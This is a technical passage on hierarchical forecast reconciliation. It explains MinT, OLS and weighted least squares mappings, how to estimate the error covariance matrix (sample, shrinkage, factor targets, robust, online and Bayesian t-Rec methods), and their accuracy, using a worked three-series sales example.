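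OLS improves on the base forecasts in total error variance, but it can make individual forecasts worse. Suppose again that a contract fixes sales in region B, so that B's forecast is always exact and the variance of the gap is 11. MinT leaves B's forecast unchanged, but OLS adds a third of the gap to it, which raises its error variance from 0 to 11/9, or about 1.2.

A guaranteed improvement can still be very small. Nguyen and colleagues tested their artificial example with a hidden factor, using the ideal forecast of each series given only its own past. The mean squared errors of the three series summed to 8.600 for these base forecasts, 8.583 for OLS and 8.569 for MinT with the true W. MinT reduced the total by only 0.4 per cent because the base forecasts were already close to adding up.

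Smaller variances also allow narrower prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. If the errors in the sales example are normally distributed, a 95 per cent interval for region A extends 6.8 units on either side of the base forecast, 5.9 on either side of the OLS forecast and 5.7 on either side of the MinT forecast.

Principato and colleagues proved a similar result for conformal prediction, a method that sets interval limits from the sizes of past errors. Among all mappings that satisfy the constraint, MinT's gives every series the smallest expected squared interval length. Their proof assumes that the errors are independent from one period to the next and follow a distribution from the elliptical family, which includes the normal. They acknowledge that time series often violate independence.

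### How much of the variance reconciliation can remove

The part of W that would remain even with perfect forecasting models limits what reconciliation can remove. With β again as the conditional mean of the bottom series given the recorded history, each base error splits into two parts:

```
y − ŷ = (y − Sβ) + (Sβ − ŷ)
```

The first part is the shock, which nobody could have predicted from the history. The second is the forecaster's deviation from the ideal forecast. Wickramasuriya shows that the products of shocks and deviations average zero, because shocks average zero whatever the history has been. Therefore W = SΩSᵀ + Σ, where Ω is the covariance matrix of the shocks to the bottom series and Σ is the covariance matrix of the deviations.

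Suppose that in the sales example the shocks to A and B have variances of 6 and 3 and are unrelated, and that the three forecasters' deviations have variances of 2, 6 and 2 and are also unrelated:

```
        W                    SΩSᵀ                  Σ
[ 11   6   3 ]         [  9   6   3 ]        [ 2   0   0 ]
[  6  12   0 ]    =    [  6   6   0 ]   +    [ 0   6   0 ]
[  3   0   5 ]         [  3   0   3 ]        [ 0   0   2 ]
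```

The shocks account for 18 of the total variance of 28, and no reweighting of the forecasts can remove that part. MinT works only on the remaining 10:

| | T | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Deviations before MinT | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Deviations after MinT | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |

MinT reduces the trace by only 16 per cent, but it removes 44 per cent of the variance that better forecasting could have removed.

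The split also proves that the 2011 regression, which uses Σ, gives the same answer as MinT. Multiplying W by U removes the term SΩSᵀ, because SᵀU = 0, and leaves

```
WU = ΣU    and    UᵀWU = UᵀΣU
```

The second form of the formula for G contains W only through these two products, so replacing W with Σ does not change G. The two problems have the same solution because the difference between the outcome and its conditional mean is a shock that the forecasts cannot help to predict. A direct calculation confirms this for the sales example:

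```
(SᵀΣ⁻¹S)⁻¹               Ω               (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹
[  2.4  −1.2 ]       [ 6   0 ]         [  8.4  −1.2 ]
[ −1.2   1.6 ]   +   [ 0   3 ]    =    [ −1.2   4.6 ]
```

The matrix on the left describes how far the reconciled regional forecasts are from the ideal ones. Adding the covariance matrix of the shocks gives the full error covariance matrix of the reconciled forecasts.

A forecaster can estimate W from past errors, but W does not determine the split. If the shocks had variances of 5 and 3, a different Σ would produce the same W, and the variance that no one can remove would be 16 instead of 18. The MinT mapping is the same in both cases, so the forecaster does not need to know which case is correct.

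The split fails when a forecaster has advance information about the shocks, as a finance ministry does when it already has next year's payment schedule. Deviations from the history-based ideal then help to predict the shocks, so the products of the two no longer average zero. WU can then differ from ΣU, and the 2011 regression and MinT can give different mappings. The proof that MinT minimises the trace still holds because it uses W, the covariance matrix of the actual errors.

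### Where unbiasedness enters

The proof that G\* minimises error variance does not assume unbiased forecasts. However, forecast users care about mean squared error, which is the variance plus the squared bias.

Suppose that the forecast for region A is 4 units too high on average and W stays the same. MinT spreads this bias over all three series. The average errors, measured as outcome minus forecast, go from (0, −4, 0) to (−0.8, −1.6, 0.8):

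| | T | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error before | 11 | 28 | 5 | 44 |
| Variance after MinT | 10.6 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 23.6 |
| Squared average error after MinT | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Mean squared error after MinT | 11.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 | 27.4 |

The total still falls a long way because MinT gives the biased forecast a weight of only 0.4 in the new forecast for A. But the guarantee for each series no longer holds, and reconciliation made the unbiased forecasts for T and B slightly worse. The total of 27.4 is also not the lowest available under the constraint. A mapping that added 0.85 of the gap to A and 0.08 to B would reach 25.1.

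A forecaster could find that mapping by replacing W with the matrix of average products of the raw errors, since the proof works for any matrix of this kind. The bias would remain, and the constraint would lose its original purpose of keeping unbiased forecasts unbiased.

This literature uses two kinds of unbiasedness. Forecasts are unconditionally unbiased when their errors average zero in the long run, which is enough to make the trace equal to the long-run mean squared error. A forecast that is 4 units too high every summer and 4 too low every winter is unconditionally unbiased because the seasonal errors cancel on average. Those errors count as variance in W.

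Wickramasuriya and colleagues assume conditional unbiasedness, which is stronger. It requires the errors to average zero given everything observed so far in all the series, which rules out the seasonal pattern. Nguyen and colleagues call this a very strong requirement.

Conditional unbiasedness is especially hard to achieve for forecasts computed from the recorded data alone. Once the history is known, such a forecast is a fixed number, so it is conditionally unbiased only if it equals the conditional mean. Conditional means add up across the hierarchy, so forecasts that are conditionally unbiased but incoherent must contain something from outside the recorded data, such as random variation in judgement or private information.

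Ordinary statistical forecasts that don't add up therefore violate the stronger assumption. If they are unbiased in the long run, MinT with the true W still gives the lowest long-run mean squared error that the constraint allows. But the history may contain information, unused by MinT, that would improve the forecasts further.

### Is the constraint necessary?

Researchers agree that SGS = S is enough to keep unbiased forecasts unbiased, but they disagree about whether it is necessary. If the base forecasts are conditionally unbiased, their mean is Sβ and the mean of the reconciled forecasts is SGSβ. The reconciled forecasts are therefore unbiased when

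```
SGSβ = Sβ
```

Wickramasuriya and colleagues state that reconciled forecasts are unbiased if and only if SGS = S. Hyndman and colleagues used the same condition in 2011 to argue that top-down forecasts can never be unbiased, since no set of shares satisfies it.

Nguyen and colleagues object that the equation has to hold only for values of β that can occur. In their artificial example, the hidden factor affects both parts equally, so their conditional means are always equal and β has the form (c, c). A top-down forecast that divides the total equally starts with an unbiased forecast of 2c and gives c to each part, so the forecasts for the parts are also unbiased. Yet the mapping violates the constraint, since it would turn coherent forecasts of 100, 70 and 30 into 100, 50 and 50. The violation does no harm here because the two parts never have different conditional means.

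The disagreement comes from an assumption that some papers leave unstated. Ando and Narita derive the constraint by requiring unbiasedness for every possible conditional mean, and Principato and colleagues likewise assume a model rich enough for β to take any value. The constraint is necessary under that assumption, but without it Nguyen and colleagues are right that the constraint is only sufficient, and the claim that top-down forecasts can never be unbiased is false.

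Exceptions are possible whenever the conditional means of the bottom series depend on fewer factors than there are series. Nguyen and colleagues consider this quite conceivable for at least some components of a disaggregated data set. Top-down forecasting needs the stricter condition that the expected shares stay fixed. If region A's expected share rises from 60 to 70 per cent every December, a fixed share of 60 per cent biases the December forecasts.

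The constraint is even less necessary for unconditional unbiasedness, because the equation has to hold only for the long-run average of the bottom series. If sales average 60 in A and 40 in B, the errors of top-down forecasts with shares of 60 and 40 per cent average zero in the long run, even if the expected shares change from month to month.

The dispute matters because the optimality proof shows only that MinT is the best mapping that satisfies SGS = S, which is not always the best unbiased mapping. Suppose that A's expected share in the sales example is always 60 per cent, with the same shocks and deviations as before. Top-down forecasts are then unbiased. The deviation of the forecast for T has a variance of 2, which becomes 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 for A and 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 for B. Adding the shock variances gives error variances of 11 for T, 6.72 for A and 3.32 for B. Their total is 21.0, which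 is lower than MinT's 23.6.

Top-down does better here because it uses the fact that the regions' expected shares are fixed, which MinT does not use. A forecaster rarely knows this about the shares, and the constraint protects against bias whether or not they are fixed. Some later methods drop the constraint and learn such regularities from past data.

### One month at a time

MinT's guarantee applies to average error, so its forecasts can be less accurate than the base or OLS forecasts in a single month. Suppose the regional forecasts turn out to be exactly right, with sales of 60 in A and 40 in B, and so 100 in total. The base forecasts of 105 for T, 60 for A and 40 for B then have a total squared error of 25, all from T. MinT's forecasts of 104, 63 and 41 raise the total squared error to 26, while the OLS forecasts lower it to 16.7.

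| Actual sales (T, A, B) | Base | MinT | OLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 60, 40 | 25 | 26 | 16.7 |
| 102, 57, 45 | 43 | 56 | 34.7 |
| 104, 64, 40 | 17 | 2 | 8.7 |

OLS lowers the squared error by 8.3 in every row, for a geometric reason. Panagiotelis, Athanasopoulos and colleagues developed this geometric view in the 2021 article *Forecast reconciliation: A geometric view with new insights on bias correction*.

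The three forecasts can be treated as a point in three-dimensional space. The coherent points, where T = A + B, form a plane. The base forecasts lie off this plane, but the outcome always lies on it. A mapping that satisfies the constraint is a projection, which moves every point onto the plane and leaves points already there unchanged. If the base forecasts are unbiased, their mean lies on the plane, so the projection leaves it unchanged and the reconciled forecasts are also unbiased.

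OLS takes the shortest route to the plane and meets it at a right angle, which makes it an orthogonal projection. The base forecast, the OLS forecast and the outcome therefore form a right-angled triangle, and the longest side connects the base forecast to the outcome. By Pythagoras's theorem,

```
(base error)² = (adjustment)² + (OLS error)²
```

where each term is a sum of squares over the three series. The OLS forecast is closer to the outcome than the base forecast is, wherever on the plane the outcome falls. In the sales example, the reduction is a third of the squared gap, or 25/3 = 8.3.

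MinT moves the forecasts by −1, 3 and 1, which takes them to the plane of coherent forecasts at a slant, in an oblique projection. The triangle formed by the old point, the new point and the outcome no longer has a right angle at the new point, so the new point can be farther from the outcome than the old one was.

Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, give a condition for improvement that applies to any such move. The squared error falls when the products of each series' adjustment and its remaining error add up to more than minus half the sum of the squared adjustments. When actual sales are 100, 60 and 40, the products add up to 4 − 9 − 1 = −6 and the threshold is −11/2 = −5.5, so the forecasts get slightly worse.

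For these forecasts, MinT reduces the total squared error when region A sells more than 60.25 units, whatever region B sells. If the errors are normally distributed with the W of the example, MinT increases the total squared error about one time in six when the gap is 5. Small gaps are riskier because the possible gain is smaller, and across all months MinT increases the error about a third of the time.

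MinT still reduces the total squared error more on average, by 4.4 per month, with large gains in some months and losses in others. The gap has a variance of 10, so OLS reduces the error by an average of 10/3, or about 3.3 per month, and never increases it.

The possible losses are also limited. Wickramasuriya shows that the reconciled squared error is at most the base squared error times the square of the largest singular value of SG, which is the most that the mapping can stretch any set of errors. This value is 1 for OLS and greater than 1 for any oblique projection. For MinT in the sales example, its square is 1.32, so reconciliation cannot raise the total squared error by more than 32 per cent, whatever the outcome. With sales of 102, 57 and 45, the error rises from 43 to 56, or about 30 per cent, which is close to the worst case.

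MinT does have a guarantee for every single outcome if the user measures errors differently. As Aikawa, Yoshitake and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting with Robust Reconciliation*, restate it, the weighted squared error

```
(y − ỹ)ᵀW⁻¹(y − ỹ)
```

is never larger than the same quantity for the base forecasts. This measure counts an error for less when errors of that size and pattern are common. MinT is an orthogonal projection under this measure of distance, so Pythagoras's theorem applies again. When the regional forecasters are exactly right, the weighted error falls from 4.0 to 1.5, although the ordinary squared error rises from 25 to 26.

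Wickramasuriya and colleagues used this inequality in 2019 to argue that MinT forecasts are always at least as good as the base forecasts. Wickramasuriya credits Panagiotelis and colleagues with pointing out that this holds only for a loss that depends on W. A sales manager who pays for every unit of unsold stock has little reason to use such a loss.

A forecaster who does not know W can first choose how much weight to give each series' squared error. Principato and colleagues show that for any fixed positive weights, the projection orthogonal under those weights lowers the weighted sum of squared errors, whatever the true W is. OLS is the case with equal weights. The guarantee covers only the chosen weighted sum, so the forecast for an individual series can still get worse.

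MinT's advantage over OLS is therefore larger on average, but it depends on having the right W, which forecasters have to estimate. If a poor estimate led the firm to add none of the gap to A and 0.8 of it to B, the error variances would be 10.6, 12 and 8.2. These add up to 30.8, more than the base forecasts' 28, even though the mapping satisfies the constraint and the base forecasts are unbiased.

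## Estimating the error covariance matrix

The true W is unknown, so the main practical decision in using MinT is how to estimate it. A hierarchy often has more series than months of past errors. The standard methods differ in how much of the matrix they estimate from those errors and how much they fix by assumption.

### Five standard choices

Besides OLS, two versions of weighted least squares (WLS) use a diagonal matrix, and two versions of MinT use a full one.

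| Method | Matrix used for W | Assumption about the base errors | Quantities estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | Identity | Equal variances, no correlations | 0 |
| WLS, structural scaling | Diagonal, with the number of bottom series in each series | Variance proportional to that number, no correlations | 0 |
| WLS, variance scaling | Diagonal, with the sample variances | No correlations | m |
| MinT(Sample) | Sample covariance matrix | The record is long enough to estimate every entry | m(m + 1)/2 |
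| MinT(Shrink) | Sample matrix with its covariances reduced | The sample correlations are partly noise | m(m + 1)/2, plus the amount of reduction |

Structural scaling gives the three sales forecasts variances of 2, 1 and 1, because the total contains two bottom series. These variances would be right if every bottom series contributed an independent error of the same size, but the total's error would then be correlated with the errors of its parts, and the method leaves out that correlation. Li and colleagues credit this scaling to Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues. Their paper, *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, reconciles forecasts of one series at several time scales, such as monthly and quarterly. Like OLS, structural scaling needs no past errors, so a firm can use it when a forecaster is new or nobody recorded past judgements.

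A full covariance matrix has many more entries to estimate than a diagonal one. *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues, 2025) uses an Australian tourism hierarchy with 105 series. For this hierarchy, variance scaling estimates 105 variances, while MinT(Sample) estimates 5,565 variances and covariances.

In the sales example, the true W is known, so we can calculate how much accuracy is lost with each choice. Its variances are 11, 12 and 5, and its only nonzero covariances are 6 between T and A and 3 between T and B.

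| Method | T | A | B | True trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base forecasts | 105 | 60 | 40 | 28 |
| Bottom-up | 100 | 60 | 40 | 34 |
| WLS, structural scaling | 102.50 | 61.25 | 41.25 | 25.75 |
| OLS | 103.33 | 61.67 | 41.67 | 24.67 |
| WLS, variance scaling | 103.04 | 62.14 | 40.89 | 24.27 |
| MinT, covariances reduced by a third | 103.44 | 62.50 | 40.94 | 23.83 |
| MinT with the true W | 104 | 63 | 41 | 23.6 |

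All three diagonal matrices move the forecast for T too far. The best mapping moves it by only a fifth of the gap, while OLS moves it by a third, variance scaling by 39 per cent and structural scaling by half. All three are still much better than bottom-up forecasting. OLS achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over the base forecasts without using any past errors.

Another weakness of variance scaling is that its weights depend on the unpredictable part of the forecast errors. This part cancels out of MinT's weights, but it doesn't cancel when the matrix is diagonal. If sales in region A become more erratic, the variance scaling weights therefore change even though the forecasting hasn't become worse.

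### Why the sample matrix fails

Suppose the firm has only two months of errors, (−3, −3, 5) and (2, 1, −2), in the order T, A, B. In both months, T's error plus four times A's error plus three times B's error was zero. This is a coincidence caused by the short record. Whenever there are fewer months than series, some weighted combination of the errors is zero in every recorded month.

The sample covariance matrix implies that this combination is forecast perfectly. The base forecasts give it a value of 105 + 4 × 60 + 3 × 40 = 465, so MinT(Sample) keeps it at 465 and allows everything else to change. The reconciled forecasts are 101.9 for T, 57.4 for A and 44.6 for B. The forecast for A falls from 60 when it should rise, and the true trace of this mapping is 43, compared with 28 for the base forecasts. Variance scaling with the same two months has a true trace of 26.6.

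The first form of the formula would at least have failed visibly here, while the second gives an answer without any warning.

A record longer than the number of series removes the false certainties but not the problem. As an earlier section explained, MinT(Sample) is a regression of past errors on past gaps, so the standard theory of regression shows how much accuracy it loses. If the errors are normally distributed, independent from month to month and known to average zero, then over many possible records of N months the expected trace is

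```
minimum trace × (N − 1) / (N − k − 1)
```

where k is the number of aggregates. The sales example has one aggregate and a minimum trace of 23.6:

| Months of errors | Expected trace of MinT(Sample) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 29.5 |
| 12 | 26.0 |
| 24 | 24.7 |
| 60 | 24.0 |
| 120 | 23.8 |

With six months of errors, the firm's unreconciled forecasts would be more accurate on average than those reconciled with MinT(Sample). MinT(Sample) takes 24 months of errors to match OLS, even though this hierarchy is the smallest possible.

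The loss grows quickly with the number of aggregates. For the tourism hierarchy used by Carrara and colleagues, which has 29 aggregates, the formula gives a trace 2.2 times the minimum with 55 months of errors and 1.4 times the minimum with 110 months. For the full tourism structure, which has 221 distinct aggregates, even 228 months would give a trace 38 times the minimum.

In a review of their work on estimating covariance matrices, Ledoit and Wolf (2022) say that the sample matrix "certainly will not do" when there are about as many variables as observations. Some business records have far fewer observations than variables. *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series* (2024) includes a case with 110 series and 24 observations, where 6,105 variances and covariances must be estimated from 2,640 errors. The paper proposes an iterative algorithm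 that simplifies the estimation and finds it more accurate in several simulated settings, but it also finds ordinary MinT "remarkably robust" despite the difficulty.

### Shrinking towards the diagonal

MinT(Shrink) is a compromise between the sample matrix Ŵ and the diagonal matrix D that contains only its variances:

```
shrunk matrix = λD + (1 − λ)Ŵ
```

The shrinkage intensity λ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinkage leaves the variances unchanged and multiplies every covariance by 1 − λ, so λ = 0 gives MinT(Sample) and λ = 1 gives variance scaling. If every sample variance is positive, the matrix is invertible for any λ above 0, no matter how short the record is.

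The usual rule for λ comes from Schäfer and Strimmer, who published it in 2005 with applications in genomics:

```
λ = sum of v_ij / sum of r_ij²
```

Both sums run over all pairs of different series. Here r_ij is the sample correlation between the errors of series i and j, and v_ij is an estimate of its sampling variance, which measures how much the correlation would vary from one record to another. To calculate v_ij, the forecaster divides each series' errors by their standard deviation, multiplies the two resulting series together month by month, and divides the variance of these products by the number of months. If the ratio is above 1, the forecaster uses λ = 1.

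The rule therefore shrinks heavily when the correlations are small compared with their sampling noise. If the sample matrix in the sales example equalled the true W and the errors were normally distributed, λ would be about 7.9 divided by the number of months, or 0.66 for 12 months, 0.33 for 24 and 0.13 for 60.

With λ = 1/3, the covariances of 6 and 3 become 4 and 2. The entries of WU change from (2, −6, −2) to (5, −8, −3), and the implied variance of the gap rises from 10 to 16. MinT then adds 8/16 of the gap to A and 3/16 to B, instead of 0.6 and 0.2. If the sample matrix is exactly right, the error variances of the reconciled forecasts sum to 23.83, about 1 per cent more than without shrinkage. But shrinkage limits the damage when the sample matrix is badly wrong.

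*Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) connects shrinkage with ridge regression, a form of regression that penalises coefficients for moving away from chosen starting values. Rønlev-Knudsen, Madsen and Møller (2026), in *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models*, restate the result. The starting values are the weights from variance scaling, and the past gaps have to provide the evidence for moving away from them. In the sales example, the share of the gap added to A is

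```
[(1 − λ) × 6 + λ × 12] / [(1 − λ) × 10 + λ × 28]
```

which runs from 0.6 with no shrinkage to 12/28, or 0.43, with full shrinkage.

The rule minimises the expected squared error of the estimated correlations, which does not necessarily minimise the error of the reconciled forecasts. The diagonal target is also wrong in most hierarchies, because an unexpected jump in a region's sales causes errors in the same direction for both the region and the total. Shrinking removes part of this real covariance along with the noise.

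The usual advice to shrink goes back to Wickramasuriya and colleagues, who proposed MinT(Shrink) in 2019 and compared the estimators in simulations. In one of their designs, which Carrara and colleagues later adapted, each bottom series is the sum of a trend, a quarterly seasonal pattern and an error that is correlated across series. Carrara and colleagues describe the shrinkage estimator as the usual choice today, and say that newer versions, which shrink towards two targets, bring only limited improvements or take much more computation.

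### Longer horizons

A forecast for six months ahead has a different error covariance matrix from a forecast for next month. Most software has only one-step errors to work with, so Wickramasuriya and colleagues assume that the matrix keeps its shape and only grows:

```
W_h = k_h W_1
```

where h is the horizon and k_h a positive number. The forecaster does not need to know k_h, because it cancels out of the mapping:

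```
G = (Sᵀ(k_h W_1)⁻¹S)⁻¹Sᵀ(k_h W_1)⁻¹
  = k_h (SᵀW_1⁻¹S)⁻¹ × (1/k_h) SᵀW_1⁻¹
  = (SᵀW_1⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW_1⁻¹
```

If all the variances and covariances in the sales example double for forecasts two months ahead, WU becomes (4, −12, −4) and the variance of the gap becomes 20. A gap of 5 still changes the forecasts by −1, 3 and 1.

The assumption fails when some forecasts deteriorate faster than others. In the split of W used earlier, the three forecasters' deviations from the ideal forecasts had variances of 2, 6 and 2. Suppose that six months ahead the variance for region A triples to 18 while the other two do not change. The best share of the gap to assign to A is then 18/22, or 0.82, but a mapping based on one-month errors would still use 0.6.

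Prediction intervals do require k_h, since their width depends on the size of the errors. According to Carrara and colleagues, there is no standard way to estimate the matrix beyond one step. Some researchers use rules of thumb for k_h, while others calculate residuals several steps ahead and estimate a separate matrix for each horizon. Estimating separate matrices avoids the assumption that they are proportional. However, six-month-ahead forecasts made a month apart are affected by five months of the same unexpected events, so their errors provide less information than the same number of independent errors would.

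Forecasters often estimate the matrix from in-sample residuals, which tend to be smaller than actual forecast errors because the model was fitted to those months. If the residuals are too small by the same factor in every series, that factor also cancels and G is unaffected. But if region A's model has many more parameters than the others, its residuals will shrink the most, and MinT will give A's forecast too much weight.

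### A target with a common factor

Li and colleagues replace the diagonal target with one that allows errors to move together. They assume that every series' error is a multiple of one common factor plus noise of its own:

```
error of series i = constant_i + β_i × factor + noise_i
```

The factor in a given month is the average error across all series. Regressing each series' errors on it gives β_i and the variance of the noise. The covariance between two series' errors is the product of their βs and the variance of the factor. For m series, the target requires estimating only about 2m numbers. Li and colleagues combine the target with the sample matrix, choosing the weight on the target by a rule that Ledoit and Wolf developed for stock returns.

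In the sales example, the factor model gives covariances of 7.8 between T and A, 3.5 between T and B, and 3.1 between A and B, where the true values are 6, 3 and 0. It captures the covariance between the total and each region but also produces one between the regions, where none exists. Reconciling with this target alone gives a true trace of 24.5, slightly worse than variance scaling. Mixing it with the sample covariance at a shrinkage intensity of one third gives 23.7, slightly better than the 23.8 from shrinking towards the diagonal.

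Li and colleagues tested the method on two Australian data sets, and measured accuracy by the average root mean squared error (RMSE) over all series:

| | Electricity generation | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 23 | 63 |
| Observations per series | 366 days | 163 months |
| Base forecasts | 11.58 | 24.84 |
| OLS | 11.39 | 22.95 |
| MinT(Sample) | 11.16 | 24.14 |
| MinT(Shrink) | 11.09 | 24.74 |
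| Factor target | 11.08 | 22.60 |

For electricity, the choice of target hardly matters. For unemployment, MinT(Shrink) barely improves on the base forecasts, and OLS does better than both standard versions of MinT. All the reconciliation methods make the forecast of total unemployment worse. Its RMSE rises from 116 to 149 with MinT(Shrink) and to 128 with OLS.

One possible reason is that Li and colleagues used the covariance matrix of one-month-ahead errors for all horizons up to 12 months. The unemployment results also come from only 21 starting dates with overlapping forecast periods, so they are weak evidence for a general ranking.

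MinT amounts to a weighted average of several candidate forecasts for each bottom series. Li and colleagues also tried to stabilise the weights directly, by adding a penalty that pulls them towards equality. They chose the penalty's strength on held-out data. In the unemployment data, the penalty reduced the RMSE of MinT(Sample) from 24.14 to 22.62, almost the same as the factor target achieved without a penalty. Combining the penalty with the factor target gave the best result, 22.34. The penalty barely improved MinT(Shrink) in either data set.

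Most of these gains came from solving a separate problem for each bottom series. Once a penalty is added, this no longer gives the same answer as a joint solution, because it ignores the covariances between different series' candidates, which are hard to estimate.

### Optimising for the worst case

Aikawa and colleagues instead look for a mapping that performs well even if the estimate of W is wrong. They first build a range for each entry of W⁻¹. They sample months from the record with replacement to make a new record of the same length, calculate a shrunk inverse matrix from it, and repeat this 5,000 times. The range for each entry is a central portion of its 5,000 values. They choose the portion, between 50 and 100 per cent, that gives the best forecasts on held-out data.

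They then choose the mapping that minimises the weighted sum of squared past errors under the least favourable matrix in these ranges:

```
minimise over G the largest value, over all permitted M, of
sum over past months of (y − SGŷ)ᵀM(y − SGŷ)
```

They show that this is equivalent to a semidefinite programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. The method took tens of seconds for hierarchies of 10 to 35 series, and they say it would be impractical for very large ones.

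The results on four data sets were mixed. For Walmart sales, the method's RMSE for the total was 18 per cent lower than the base forecasts', compared with 3 per cent lower for MinT. For tourism, the method forecast the national total most accurately, but its RMSE for the 27 zones was only 16 per cent lower than the base forecasts', compared with 39 per cent lower for MinT.

However, the uncertainty about W cannot explain these differences, because the worst case does not change the best mapping. The actual series add up, so y − SGŷ = S(b − Gŷ), and the problem is to predict the bottom series b from the base forecasts. An ordinary regression of each bottom series on all the base forecasts gives the smallest weighted sum of squares for every permitted M, because any other G adds a term that cannot be negative, as in the proof that MinT minimises every weighted sum of variances. A mapping that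 is best for every M is also best for the least favourable one, so the same regression solves the problem however wide the ranges are.

The gains more likely come from leaving the constraint SGS = S out of the optimisation. Without it, the regression can correct biases in the base forecasts that MinT leaves in place, but it can also overfit. In the tourism data it estimates 35 coefficients for each zone from 68 quarters, which may be why it did poorly there. Aikawa and colleagues instead suggest that the estimated W was already close to the truth there, so protecting against errors in it made the forecasts too conservative.

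The worst-case approach would still not be useful with the constraint added. By the same argument, its solution would be MinT with W replaced by the average products of the raw past errors, regardless of the ranges.

### Updating the weights as new errors arrive

The methods so far estimate one matrix from a fixed record of forecast errors. If a forecaster improves or a firm replaces its software, the old errors no longer reflect how the current forecasts perform. Rønlev-Knudsen and colleagues update the weights after each new observation and gradually discount older observations.

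Their method uses the regression of past errors on past gaps. It stores two running totals, K for the products of the gaps with each other and L for the products of the gaps with the bottom errors. At each step, the program multiplies both totals by a forgetting factor slightly below 1 and adds the new products:

```
new K = factor × old K + gap × gapᵀ
new L = factor × old L + gap × errorᵀ
weights = (K + Q)⁻¹(L + Qθ₀)
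```

Q sets the strength of a ridge penalty, and θ₀ contains the weights the penalty pulls towards. The program never has to store the full history.

In the sales example, suppose that a long record with a factor of 0.995 and no penalty has given K = 2,000, with L = 1,200 for region A and 400 for region B. The shares are then 0.6 and 0.2. This month, the gap was 5, region A sold 3 units less than forecast and region B sold 5 more. K becomes 0.995 × 2,000 + 25 = 2,015. L becomes 1,179 for A and 423 for B, so the shares change to 0.585 and 0.210. With a factor of 0.95 and correspondingly smaller totals, the same month would change them to 0.46 and 0.29. A smaller factor lets the shares adapt faster, but it also lets one unusual month distort them more.

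Rønlev-Knudsen and colleagues set θ₀ to zero, which pulls the forecasts towards bottom-up. This target is simpler than the one MinT(Shrink) uses, but it can be a poor choice where bottom-up forecasts are weak. In the sales example, a penalty that halves both shares would raise the true trace from 23.6 to 26.2. They warn forecasters to consider whether the series they care about will benefit.

They tested the method on three years of hourly heat demand in three areas of Aarhus, Denmark. The hierarchy consists of 24 hourly forecasts and their sums over 6, 12 and 24 hours. With hourly updates, reconciliation lowered the RMSE in every area, at every level and for every horizon. Updating only once a day generally gave less accurate forecasts and less stable estimates of their variance. This was somewhat surprising, since hourly updates use the same observations many times and so violate the assumption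 of independent errors.

Hourly updates also discount old observations faster than daily ones. Both used a forgetting factor of 0.995 at each update, so an observation's weight halves after about 138 hours with hourly updates but about 138 days with daily ones. This difference may account for part of the advantage of hourly updates.

### How uncertain the weights are

Errors in the estimate of W affect the weights and therefore the reconciled forecasts. Because the weights are regression coefficients, *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* can calculate standard errors for them. With 24 typical months in the sales example, the standard errors are about 0.19 for A's share of 0.6 and 0.14 for B's share of 0.2. The firm could be fairly confident that region A should receive part of the gap, but the data would not rule out a share of zero for B. Forecasters could use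 these standard errors to test the weights and drop those that are not significantly different from zero.

The usual calculation of MinT's prediction intervals treats the estimated W as exact, which makes the intervals too narrow.

Carrara and colleagues correct this with a Bayesian method called t-Rec, which uses a distribution of possible matrices. It starts from an inverse-Wishart prior for W, a standard distribution over covariance matrices. The prior is centred on the shrunk error covariance matrix of two simple forecasting methods, one that repeats the last value and one that repeats the value from the same season a year earlier. The method sets the prior's weight by leaving out each past error in turn and checking how well the remaining data predict it.

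The past errors then update the prior. Averaging over the covariance matrices that remain plausible turns the normal distribution of the forecasts into a t-distribution, which gives more probability to large errors. Finally, the method keeps only the outcomes that add up across the hierarchy. The result has an exact formula, and choosing the prior's weight took less than half a second for 111 series.

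Unlike MinT's intervals, those of t-Rec depend on the size of the current gap. Suppose that the firm has 12 months of errors that match the true W, and a weak prior centred on the same matrix. The 95 per cent intervals for region A extend this far on either side of the forecast:

| Gap | Base | MinT | t-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 7.4 |

If W were right, a gap of 10 would be more than three standard deviations, so such a gap is evidence that the forecasts are less reliable than the record suggests.

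On average over 10,000 simulations with one total, two parts and 12 past observations, MinT's 95 per cent intervals for the total were 10 per cent narrower than the base intervals, while t-Rec's were 2 per cent wider. The effect of the uncertainty about W disappears as the number of past observations grows.

On real tourism data, the t-Rec intervals contained the outcome more often, though still less often than the intended 95 per cent. Coverage rose from 83 to 88 per cent for Swiss data and from 86 to 91 per cent for quarterly Australian data with 25 quarters of history. The two methods' point forecasts were about equally accurate.

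When Carrara and colleagues replaced the distribution of matrices with its single most probable matrix, the point forecasts hardly changed, but the intervals were the worst of all the versions they compared. This supports the explanation that uncertainty about the matrix itself matters. They tested only one-step forecasts and acknowledge that the inverse-Wishart prior has weaknesses when there are many series.

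### When a diagonal matrix is safer

A diagonal matrix reduces accuracy because it ignores real correlations, but so do the noisy entries of a full matrix. In the sales example, the true trace with OLS is 4.5 per cent above the minimum, and MinT(Sample) needs 24 months of data to match this. If OLS were also 4.5 per cent above the minimum in the tourism hierarchy with 29 aggregates, MinT(Sample) would need about 670 months, or 56 years. Shrinkage reduces the amount of data needed, but there is no equally simple formula for the reduction.

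A diagonal matrix is therefore the safer choice when the record of errors is short compared with the number of aggregates, or when most of it predates a change in the forecasting methods. Variance scaling needs enough errors to estimate one variance per series. With fewer, OLS and structural scaling are the only usable options of the five.

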